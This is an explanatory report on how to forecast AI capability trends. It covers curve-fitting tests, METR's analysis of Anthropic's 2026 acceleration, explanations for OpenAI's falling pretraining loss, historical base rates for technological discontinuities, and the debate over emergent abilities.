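| Single line | a + bt | Not at all |
| Reasoning split | separate lines for reasoning and other models | One jump and one new rate |
| Piecewise line | a straight line with one bend if BIC favours it | One new rate at most |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises steadily |
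| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises, depending on p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Rises in proportion to itself |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

The out-of-sample test used an expanding window. For the ECI, Epoch AI first fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024 and predicted the later ones. It then added the next model, refitted every curve and predicted again, repeating this until the data ran out. The size of the errors at each step is the root mean square error:

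RMSE = √[Σ(predicted − actual)² / m]

Here m is the number of predictions. Epoch AI calculated this for the next model alone and for all models within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It chose six months as the main horizon before comparing the curves, so it could not pick a horizon that favoured a particular curve. This test needs no explicit penalty for parameters, because a curve that fits noise will usually predict the next models badly.

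To test how robust the rankings were, Epoch AI removed one observation at a time and ranked the curves again. For versions of the data with a value for every day, it removed consecutive blocks of 10%. A curve joined the "best-performing" set if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these runs. Epoch AI calls the procedure approximate. The procedure can reveal a result that depends on one model, but it can't show what another set of models would have looked like.

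Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions on the ECI, time horizon and mathematics. Reasoning models started higher than the others and then improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML V2, a single line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests that this benchmark gives models little chance to use the skills companies have been training, since it allows them five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A real break may also have gone undetected because the record before reasoning models is short.

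The reasoning split benefits from hindsight, and no out-of-sample test removes that advantage. In June 2024 there were no public reasoning models, so a forecaster had no reason to give them a separate line. Epoch AI tested whether the split predicts well once someone knows which models belong on which side. The split describes what happened in 2024 well, but the same method might not have warned anyone of the change.

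### Similar fits, different futures

Several accelerating curves performed nearly as well as the reasoning split on each of the three metrics. A smooth curve and a bent line can stay close together for years, especially when there are few models and their scores are noisy. Vera-Valdés (2026), in *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends*, proves that, given enough data, a break test will find a break in a smoothly accelerating series. The break date it gives may not correspond to any event.

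Suppose an index gains 30 points in three years. The next table shows the total gain since the start for four curves that fit this. One is a bent line that rises by 6 points a year in the first half of the period and 14 in the second. The others are 4t + 2t², 10(2^(t/1.5) − 1) and 180/(6 − t) − 30, where t is the number of years since the start. Throughout the three years, all four curves are less than two points apart.

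| Curve | After 1.5 years | After 3 years | 6 months later | 1 year later | 2 years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bent line | 9 | 30 | 37 | 44 | 58 |
| Quadratic | 10.5 | 30 | 38.5 | 48 | 70 |
| Exponential | 10 | 30 | 40 | 53 | 91 |
| Hyperbola | 10 | 30 | 42 | 60 | 150 |

The 13 reasoning models scatter around their ECI line by a little over one point, so past data could hardly separate these curves. Six months later, the hyperbola is five points above the bent line, and a few new models could rule out one or the other, but the quadratic is only 1.5 points above the bent line. After two years, the gap between the quadratic and the bent line is 12 points, and a year after that the hyperbola reaches infinity.

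Epoch AI's six-month test therefore supports using an accelerated trend for forecasts of about six months, where the choice of curve matters fairly little. It gives much less guidance for 2030. Extending the bent line assumes that the pace changed once, in 2024, while extending the exponential assumes that the pace will keep rising. A forecaster can't choose between them from the fit alone and needs evidence about what is driving progress.

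Climate data show that a longer record doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Vera-Valdés fitted three accelerating curves to 672 monthly temperatures from 1970 to 2025, and all three fit almost equally well. Extended to 2050, the slowest curve gave 1.96 to 2.16°C of warming and the fastest gave 2.50 to 3.48°C, depending on the dataset.

### How the choice of data can create a break

Most break tests on AI progress use only models that set a record on release. This keeps weak and cheap models from lowering the trend, but record scores reflect luck as well as ability. Suppose companies release five equally good models in one year and 20 in the next, with no improvement, and each score has a random error of two points. The top score will be about 2.3 points too high on average in the first year and 3.7 in the second. The extra releases alone would look like 1.4 points of progress.

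When release dates are uneven, a single model can strongly affect the estimated trend. After GPT-4 in March 2023, no model set a new ECI record until Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, and its score was only 0.3 points higher. Removing GPT-4 raises the slope of the line for non-reasoning models from 6.4 to 10.8 points a year and shrinks the speed-up associated with reasoning models from 2.2 times to 1.3 times. The slow year was probably real, and GPT-4 belongs in the record. The April study also included an earlier model, GPT-3.5 from March 2022. Still, the size of the acceleration depends heavily on a period with very few data points.

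Ordinary least squares counts every model equally, so a month with five releases carries five times the weight of a month with one. To check for such effects, Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways. One version used only record-setting models, and another used all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two were daily series, one that held the best score flat until the next record and one that drew a straight line between records. Epoch AI's main conclusions were the same in all four.

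Repeated testing can also produce false breaks. Twelve independent tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Tests repeated after each new model share most of their data, so the chance is lower, but still well above 5%. Vera-Valdés tested for faster warming at the end of each of 432 months. Without a correction for repeated testing, the result became significant in 2016 or 2017 and stayed so for three of the five temperature datasets. With the correction, those three first passed the threshold between mid-2023 and mid-2024, and the other two never did.

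Finally, breaks in three metrics may not be three independent pieces of evidence. Ho and colleagues' benchmarks include FrontierMath, MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, which are also part of Epoch AI's mathematics index. METR's tasks are different, but its trend covers many of the same models. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises the deeper worry that benchmark designers choose tasks that separate the best current models, so the tests change along with the models they measure. If so, the ECI and time horizon trends could both have bent in 2024 partly because of how researchers measured progress.

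If each of the three metrics independently favoured a break by 5 to 1, together they would favour it by 125 to 1. If they all contained the same information, the combined figure would still be 5 to 1. The real figure is in between, so a forecaster who multiplies the three ratios will put too much weight on the new regime.

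## Finding what caused a break and whether it will last

Suppose an index has been rising by 15 points a year, and then the next few models score above that trend. The table shows four courses the index could be on. Each figure is the gain in points since the break.

| What happened | 2 months | 4 months | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A jump of 5 points, then the old pace | 7.5 | 10 | 12.5 | 20 | 35 |
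| The pace doubles for six months, then returns to normal | 5 | 10 | 15 | 22.5 | 37.5 |
| The pace doubles for good | 5 | 10 | 15 | 30 | 60 |
| The pace starts at 25 points a year and doubles every year | 4.4 | 9.4 | 14.9 | 36 | 108 |

At two, four and six months, the four cases are at most about three points apart, not much more than the usual scatter of individual models. After two years, they range from 35 to 108 points. The first row is a level shift, the third is a slope change, and the fourth is superexponential growth. The temporary doubling in the second row also ends as a level shift, but for the first six months it is identical to the lasting doubling in the third row, so no statistical test on those months could separate them. To tell them apart, a forecaster has to find out what made progress speed up and whether that cause can continue.

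### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR investigated this question at one company, Anthropic. A small team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 reviewing Anthropic's data on model performance, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The main public result is METR's estimate that the AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (EconoTimes, 2026, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*). *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) puts the faster rate at about 29 points a year and the earlier one at about 15.

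Lorica reports that the ratio ranges from 1.1, which would leave hardly any break to explain, to 2.9, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. It was 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's, but they are not independent evidence because both used the company's data. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that a private version of the same report had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

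Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, to AI. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it.

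The 80% is a share of the speed-up, not the probability that a feedback loop has begun, so a forecaster should not use it as the weight on that regime. Lifland and colleagues convert METR's figures into a speed-up of 1.7 from AI alone. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is a factor of 1.74, which leaves a factor of 1.15 for everything else. Even if that split is right, the AI part could be a lasting gain from good tools, which would make the line steeper without making it curve upwards.

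Some of the people METR spoke to favoured other causes. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring. One called it the biggest factor, and the other called it one of the two biggest. Another researcher favoured a factor other than AI, but Anthropic redacted what it was.

### Whether Mythos was a jump

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored so well that it could account for much of the apparent break. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, with progress at the old pace before and after it. Anthropic's unreleased models don't fit that pattern, because their scores keep rising faster than the old pace after the jump. Including the newest of them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

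A jump and a steeper slope can also occur together. dprkay used Claude to refit METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and found that the slope afterwards was 1.63 times the earlier one. Starting the steeper slope ten weeks later, to give researchers time to use the new model, raised the ratio to 1.69. Including the jump lowers the estimated speed-up but hardly changes the forecast, since dprkay still estimates a slope of 27 to 29 points a year for Mythos-class models.

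*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written soon after Mythos appeared, describes four possible causes and whether each would last. Mythos's score might have been a fluke. Anthropic might have increased training compute by an unusually large amount, which would bring future progress forward, but compute could not keep growing at that rate. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times as large. AI might have been learning general skills for long tasks, in which case progress on such tasks would keep accelerating. Or AI might have made Anthropic's researchers much more productive. According to the post, the fluke and the one-time increase in compute are the most plausible causes.

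The post also lists results that would help to decide, and two of them came in within weeks. On the AECI, Mythos looked like six months of progress in two. If that was right, its 80% time horizon should have been about six hours, but METR's estimate in May was 3.1 hours, nearly one doubling short. The other test was whether the next one or two large releases would also be above trend on the ECI. With Claude Fable 5 in June, a single straight line fit the ECI record again. By early summer the evidence favoured a modest jump or nothing unusual, and the case for a steeper slope rests mainly on models that outsiders can't test.

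METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. As dprkay points out, this could mean only that compute doesn't explain the change in slope, in which case it might still explain a jump. A later report from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), fits METR's view. It quotes Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far fewer. But a small total can still be a large increase over the previous model, so only compute figures for each model would settle the question.

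### Reinforcement learning reaching Anthropic late

nostalgebraist's rival explanation, that the speed-up from reinforcement learning reached Anthropic a year after OpenAI, rests on how often progress has sped up. If AI agents had caused a second break at the frontier in 2025, progress there should by now be about four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up only once, and each company's progress was roughly linear before and after. The break that Epoch AI found in 2024 was mostly OpenAI's, because OpenAI's models held most of the records at the time. Anthropic's models showed no break that year.

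Kaplan's December figures give some idea of how much reinforcement learning had helped each company. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, reproduces losses and AECI scores for seven models. The three Claude models have nearly equal losses.

| Model | Released | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
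| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | nearly equal | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | nearly equal | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | nearly equal | 140 |

From GPT-4o to o3, OpenAI gained 22 points in 11 months, or 24 a year, with almost no improvement in loss. Anthropic gained 10 points in eight months across models with similar loss, or 15 a year, the same rate as its old AECI trend. So training after pretraining was already driving Anthropic's progress in early 2025, but less than it was driving OpenAI's. This is roughly what nostalgebraist's explanation requires, which is that most of Anthropic's gain was still to come.

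The explanation also requires that something changed at Anthropic in the autumn of 2025, such as a large expansion of reinforcement learning. METR could check this because Anthropic gave it figures on reinforcement learning and on the compute used in each area of training. METR is confident that compute growth was not the cause, which is evidence against a simple expansion. But Anthropic could still have shifted existing compute towards reinforcement learning or found better methods for it.

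#### When AI could have started to help

The timing suggests that AI was not the main cause at first. *Anthropic's Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026 but less than 1% in February, four months after the break. AI can also speed up work it doesn't lead, but estimates of its total effect in the spring were low too. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, thought that Mythos made Anthropic's researchers about 1.6 times as productive. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimates that this made overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast, because research also needs compute.

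METR's 80% is about what sustains the faster pace now, while nostalgebraist explains how that pace began. METR agrees that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025, so the two disagree less than they first appear to.

The two accounts are still hard to reconcile. Lifland and colleagues' model uses a factor of 1.2 for AI's contribution in May and 1.7 in November. If those figures are right and Anthropic's total pace was 1.9 times the old one throughout, everything else must have contributed a factor of about 1.6 in May and only 1.1 in November. The gains from reinforcement learning would have had to shrink about as fast as the gains from automation grew. That could happen if, as dprkay suspects, reinforcement learning already takes so much of the training compute that its share can't double again. dprkay prefers a simpler explanation, that the pace was about 1.5 times the old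 one for much of 2026 and reached double the old one only recently. The AECI data include so few models, with such wide error bars, that they are consistent with both explanations.

The choice affects the next forecast. If the pace rose from 1.5 to 2 within a year, it may well rise again, but if it has stayed at 1.9 since October 2025, there is no sign that it will. The choice matters less to someone who only wants to know whether AI will be much more capable in a year, because even a steady 29 points a year is nearly twice the old rate.

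### Four explanations for OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI's loss bends much more sharply than the AECI. In Cotra and Denain's fit, the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. METR later put the speed-up at about four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

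The ratio is so large partly because the old line was almost flat. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were nearly three years apart. Loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scored about the same as GPT-4.5, from February 2025, so the first months of the steep fall only brought OpenAI's main models to a level that a larger OpenAI model had already reached.

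#### Delayed gains

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks this history explains the bend and calls it the "null hypothesis to beat". OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, human researchers produced the improvements at an ordinary pace, but OpenAI could use them only when its pretraining problems were solved.

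From mid-February to mid-November, loss falls by about 0.12 on the steep line, compared with less than 0.02 at the old rate, so the excess is about 0.10. If the whole excess was progress that OpenAI failed to make over two years, it had been falling short by 0.05 a year, and its underlying rate was about 0.07 a year rather than 0.022. Once the backlog is gone, loss should return to that rate and fall by about 0.14 over the next two years, compared with 0.31 on the steep line.

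#### A compute catch-up

gw's account has a second part. While pretraining was in trouble, OpenAI kept acquiring chips that it couldn't put to good use in larger runs. Once the methods worked, it could scale up several times in quick succession. Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra were five to six months apart, and outside estimates put the length of the largest training runs at three to four months, so there was time for a second large run or for several that overlapped. This source of speed disappears when the runs have absorbed the spare chips. After that, compute can grow only as fast as OpenAI adds data centres.

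Compute alone is unlikely to explain a fall of 0.12 in loss. GPT-4.5 was a much larger model than GPT-4o, and its loss was 0.028 lower. If a tenfold increase in compute accounted for that entire difference, a fall of 0.12 would need more than four further tenfold increases, or over 10,000 times the compute. It would probably need even more, because each increase usually lowers loss by less than the one before. Better methods or data must have contributed a good deal, whether people or AI systems found them.

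The plot of loss against training compute that Raschka requested would help here. The new models should lie further along the old curve if OpenAI simply used more compute, and below it if OpenAI found better methods. But the plot couldn't show whether those methods were new or two years old, or whether people or AI had discovered them.

#### Automated research

The timing again makes AI an unlikely cause of the first part of the fall. A model released in March after three to four months of training must have started training in about November or December 2025, using methods OpenAI had already chosen. Anything AI contributed to it came from 2025 models. dprkay guesses that better pretraining methods take three to six months longer to reach a released model than better methods for the later stages of training.

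AI could have contributed much more to GPT-6.2 Astra and to an unreleased model from November with an even lower loss, which METR left out of its fit. If automated research is now the main cause of the decline in loss, loss should keep falling by 0.156 a year or faster after any backlog has run out. OpenAI's past loss figures can't distinguish automated research from a backlog, because either would have produced a steep decline in 2026.

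#### A measurement artefact

The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's graph may come from how the company measured loss. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out text, and that it changed its tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict. If each new token covered 5% more text, a model that predicted the whole text equally well would have a loss of 0.904 per token instead of 0.861. That difference equals two years of progress at the old rate.

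An uncorrected change of this kind would make the years before 2026 look flatter than they were, and so exaggerate the bend. It can't explain why loss then fell so quickly, unless OpenAI changed its tokeniser again. A shift in training data could explain the fall, because OpenAI measures loss on its own code, and a model that has seen more code will predict code better without necessarily improving as much at anything else. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training data as something companies adjust.

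OpenAI could test for both effects by publishing loss per character on several kinds of text. This measure doesn't depend on the tokeniser, so if the bend is just as sharp for history books as for software, neither effect explains it.

### Anthropic's loss curve

On 4 December Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve, which provides some evidence from a second company on these explanations. It runs from the first Claude model in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than OpenAI's. METR thinks this may be partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. Each company measured its models on its own code, so their loss levels aren't directly comparable.

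The difference supports gw's explanation for much of OpenAI's bend. A company that didn't stall for two years should have no backlog to release, so its line should bend less, as Anthropic's does. But Anthropic's line does seem to bend, and a problem specific to OpenAI can't explain that. Reinforcement learning at Anthropic can't explain it either, because it doesn't affect the loss. If the faster fall is real, at least part of Anthropic's recent progress has some other cause.

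Anthropic's November model has a far lower loss than earlier Claude models, and 机器之心 reports that its capability score is also well above that of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. OpenAI's unreleased November model also continued the fall in loss across that company's models. Sharp improvements at both companies in the same month would fit a shared cause, which could be AI tools that both had been using since the summer or new chips that reached both at once. One model from each company is too little data to estimate a new slope, and the companies chose which internal results to publish.

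### Why the capability indices show no break

If OpenAI's base models really improved several times as fast from February, capability indices might also have risen faster from then. According to Techkoll, METR finds no break at about that time in the ECI or in its own METR Capability Index (MCI). METR offered a possible reason in a research note on 5 December, a format that gets less review than its full reports and does not necessarily represent the whole organisation's view.

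Models differ in the quality of their base model and in how much they gain from producing more tokens while they work on a problem. The ECI and the MCI let models use output tokens flexibly, so improving either one raises the score, but only a better base model lowers the loss. METR thinks the balance between the two kinds of improvement has varied among OpenAI's models over time.

Suppose an index rises by 14 points a year, with 2 points coming from better base models and 12 from better use of output tokens. If the contributions then change to 10 and 4, progress in base models, which can be measured by loss, becomes five times as fast, but the index still rises by 14 points a year. Kaplan's figures show both kinds of progress. From GPT-4o to o3, the AECI rose by 22 points with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower on the AECI.

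The explanation is weak in that it needs one source of progress to slow down just as the other speeds up. The match need not be exact, though, because a noisy index can hide a moderate change of pace. The early part of the fall in loss was also fairly small. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 are about as far apart on loss as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which differ by 10 points on the AECI. On the ECI, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 6.6 points above GPT-5.2 Pro, which came out about four and a half months earlier. The usual pace of 14 points a year would have added about 5 points in that time, and the extra point and a half is within the scatter of individual models. On METR's fitted line, about three quarters of the fall in loss up to mid-November came after GPT-5.5. That leaves few models so far that could have shown a break in the indices.

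The indices may also be bad at detecting a break. Kinniment and colleagues found in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. When models score near the top of a test, a real acceleration will look smaller than it is. dprkay suspects that these indices tend to form straight lines anyway, because researchers design benchmarks in response to what the latest models can do.

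The AECI and the ECI disagree for a different reason. The AECI trend in METR's assessment follows Anthropic, while the ECI trend follows whichever company is ahead. Anthropic could double its pace while catching up with OpenAI, and the frontier would move no faster. This may be why METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. nostalgebraist notes that Anthropic has now caught up and is the frontier. If Anthropic keeps its new pace, the ECI trend should soon steepen too. If it was mainly catching up, the AECI trend should flatten.

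*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's time horizon with data that OpenAI and Google published on everyday tasks inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. These results and METR's finding for Anthropic can both be true, because METR's finding concerns well-defined tasks. But automation feedback has to work through real research, which involves unclear goals and shared code, so slow growth on that kind of work is some evidence against a feedback loop that is already strong.

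### What each cause predicts

The explanations differ more in what they predict for the coming year than in how well they fit the past. In the table, the first four causes concern Anthropic's AECI and the last three concern OpenAI's loss, though automated research could affect both.

| Cause | What should happen next | Data that would help to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning arriving late | The AECI stays at about 29 points a year. Other companies speed up once when they expand their own reinforcement learning. | Compute spent on reinforcement learning each month, and the date of each company's break |
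| Automated research | The pace keeps rising as models improve, and rises most where companies use AI most. Loss keeps falling at least as fast as in 2026. | Research speed with and without the latest models |
| A one-time increase in model size | The pace returns to about 15 points a year among models as large as Mythos. | Training compute for each model |
| Hiring | The pace follows the number of researchers, with a delay. | Staff numbers by research area |
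| Delayed pretraining gains | The yearly fall in loss slows to roughly 0.07. | The dates when OpenAI found each improvement and first used it |
| A compute catch-up | Loss falls more slowly once training runs use all the available chips. | Loss plotted against training compute |
| A measurement artefact | The bend shrinks or disappears on other text. | Loss per character on several kinds of text |

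Companies already hold most of these data. Anthropic has proposed that AI companies regularly publish what share of research AI performs and how they allocate compute. It also plans to let outside evaluators check such figures. A monthly record of compute allocation would be a good test of nostalgebraist's explanation, since it would show whether Anthropic expanded reinforcement learning in the autumn of 2025.

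The share of research that AI performs is harder to interpret. Better models will do more of the work regardless of what made them better, so the share will rise with capabilities even if AI does little to speed up research. A company could learn more by asking some research teams to use last year's models for a few months and comparing their progress with similar teams using the newest ones. A large gap would show that AI is speeding up research now, and a gap that widened each time the company repeated the trial would be direct evidence of compounding.

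Outsiders will probably learn first from OpenAI's next pretraining runs. If two more large runs lower loss by about 0.07 a year, delayed gains and spare compute will explain most of the 2026 fall. If loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year or faster on several kinds of text, with no matching surge in training compute, that explanation will be hard to sustain. The AECI will take longer. A return to the old pace should be visible within about six months, but telling a steady pace from one that doubles every year could take a year or more.

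## When to allow for a sudden jump

Break tests and evidence about causes help only once a trend has moved. To allow for a jump in advance, a forecaster has to estimate how often jumps happen and how large they are. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group last updated substantially in 2020, offers estimates from older technologies. It measures a jump, or discontinuity, by how many years early the progress arrived:

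J = (y₁ − y₀)/r − (t₁ − t₀)

Here y₀ is the last value before the jump, y₁ is the first value after it, t₀ and t₁ are their dates, and r is the earlier rate of progress per year. If a measure grew by two a year until it reached 600 five years ago, and it is now at 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five years, so J is 95 years. For an exponential trend, y is the logarithm of the measure.

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is worth 10 to 100 years of progress and large if it is worth at least 100. A discontinuity is robust if it lies clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend. That judgement depends on which curve is used to extend the trend. The SS Great Eastern, a nineteenth-century steamship, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of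 a hyperbolic one, which fits the earlier data better.

Ten years of progress at once is a very high threshold for a sudden jump in AI. If time horizons double every seven months, ten years of progress would take them from five hours to about 720,000 hours, or 360 working years. Most forecasters need to allow for much smaller jumps.

### A base rate from older technologies

AI Impacts looked for inventions that sounded abrupt, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, offered a bounty for further suggestions, and gathered data on 38 trends. Twenty contained at least one discontinuity equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate, and 12 contained one that was both large and robust. Ten events produced all the large, robust discontinuities: the Pyramid of Djoser, the Great Eastern, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington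 Bridge, nuclear weapons, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the intercontinental ballistic missile and a high-temperature superconductor.

Several of these events pushed one feature to an extreme at the expense of others. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, notes that the Great Eastern never filled its cargo holds and that the Paris Gun could barely hit anything smaller than a city. Trends in a single product feature, such as size, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. Broad AI indices are more like measures of how well a product does its main job. The six trends of that kind had two discontinuities in total, neither large. The investigation also covered two AI trends, image recognition and computer chess. AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the image-recognition trend in 2012, and the largest departure from the chess trend was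 about four years.

AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so its sample can't give an unbiased base rate, and it describes its figures as a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately checked 50 technologies and estimated that about four (8%) had a large, robust jump, compared with 32% of AI Impacts' trends. The paper says that even 8% might be too high.

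To turn a rate of λ jumps a year into the probability of at least one jump in T years, a forecaster can use:

P = 1 − e^(−λT)

This calculation assumes jumps arrive independently and at a constant rate. The table applies it to four possible base rates. The second rate scales down AI Impacts' yearly rate to match the 8% figure, assuming records of similar length. The last rate uses the ECI from December 2021 to September 2026, counting the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 as the only jump.

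| Base rate | Size of jump | Chance in one year | Chance in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 0.001 a year per trend | at least 100 years | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| The same rate, scaled to 4 in 50 technologies | at least 100 years | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| AI Impacts, 1.4% of new data points, with seven records a year | at least 100 years | 9% | 39% |
| ECI, one jump in 4.75 years | about nine months | 19% | 65% |

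The first and third rows come from the same investigation, but one gives a rate per year and the other a rate per data point. Centuries could pass between records for the tallest building, so each new record had a fair chance of being far above the last. AI companies set records every few weeks, usually by small margins. The rate per data point therefore exaggerates the risk of a jump in AI, and the yearly rate is the better starting point for estimating the chance of very large jumps.

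For jumps of less than a year, the AI record is more relevant but very short. One event in 4.75 years is consistent with a yearly chance of about 1% to 63% (90% interval). A forecaster could reasonably start near 20% but should revise it readily as new data arrive.

### Smooth progress and sudden success

Some jumps on one measure happen when steady progress on another reaches a required level. Grace gives the example of crossing the Atlantic. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, only six years ahead of the trend in ocean liners' speeds, but it could travel only hundreds of feet. Aeroplanes gained speed and range over the next 16 years. In 1919 one flew the whole way, about four times as fast as the best liner, so the record for the crossing jumped even though aeroplanes had improved gradually.

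Tasks with many steps can produce the same effect in AI. If a model completes each step with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task, the model completes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ. In the next table, the error rate per step starts at 8% and halves every six months.

| Years | Success per step | Length completed half the time | Success on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 8 steps | 0.02% |
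| 0.5 | 96% | 17 steps | 1.7% |
| 1 | 98% | 34 steps | 13% |
| 1.5 | 99% | 69 steps | 37% |
| 2 | 99.5% | 138 steps | 61% |
| 2.5 | 99.75% | 277 steps | 78% |

Success on the 100-step task goes from rare to common in a year and a half, while success per step rises by less than four percentage points. The same progress might look like a sudden jump to someone who saw only the long task and a slowdown to someone who saw only single steps. The task length that the model completes half the time doubles every six months throughout. A forecaster tracking that length could have predicted by the end of the first year that success on the 100-step task would pass 50% about nine months later.

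Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive the general formula for the length H that a model completes with probability s:

H = ln(s)/ln(p)

They also tested real models by having them look up numbers and keep a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best in one comparison, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 steps. Its errors did not follow the formula exactly, since models made mistakes more often as the task went on. This was partly because earlier errors in their context made further errors more likely. Newer reasoning models did not have this problem, and GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps.

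On METR's tasks, the departure goes the other way. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that an AI has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human. If so, its 80% time horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon, but METR's fitted curve for Claude Opus 4.6 makes it only about a tenth. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reports that Ord has since concluded that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. It adds that such data can't distinguish a falling failure rate from a mixture of easy and hard tasks.

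Either explanation makes thresholds less sharp. The paper cites curves for leading models with a shape parameter of 0.6 to 0.9, where 1 means a constant failure rate. With a shape parameter of 0.7 and the same 50% lengths as in the table, success on 100 steps would rise from 9% at six months to 58% at two years, compared with 1.7% to 61% at a constant failure rate.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

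Researchers argued over the same distinction in 2022 and 2023. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The paper listed dozens of examples. In one, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit arithmetic until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and then improved sharply.

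Wei and colleagues recognised that scoring only exact answers could hide gradual improvement. On six of the tasks, the probability that models assigned to the right answer was already rising while their scores were still near chance. But they thought this didn't fully explain the jumps, because some occurred on tasks where models only had to choose between categories.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that most of the apparent jumps in ability came from how the tests were scored. More than 92% of the claimed cases on BIG-Bench, a large collection of benchmarks, appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics, exact match and multiple choice. When Schaeffer and colleagues instead counted how many digits of a sum were wrong, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with model size. Larger test sets also showed that the small models'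 accuracy was above zero but too low for the original tests to detect.

Later work found that better metrics remove many but not all of the jumps. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models and compared their pretraining loss with their results on 12 sets of tasks. On four of these, including MMLU, scores stayed near chance until loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. For the two multiple-choice exams among the four, the threshold remained under continuous metrics.

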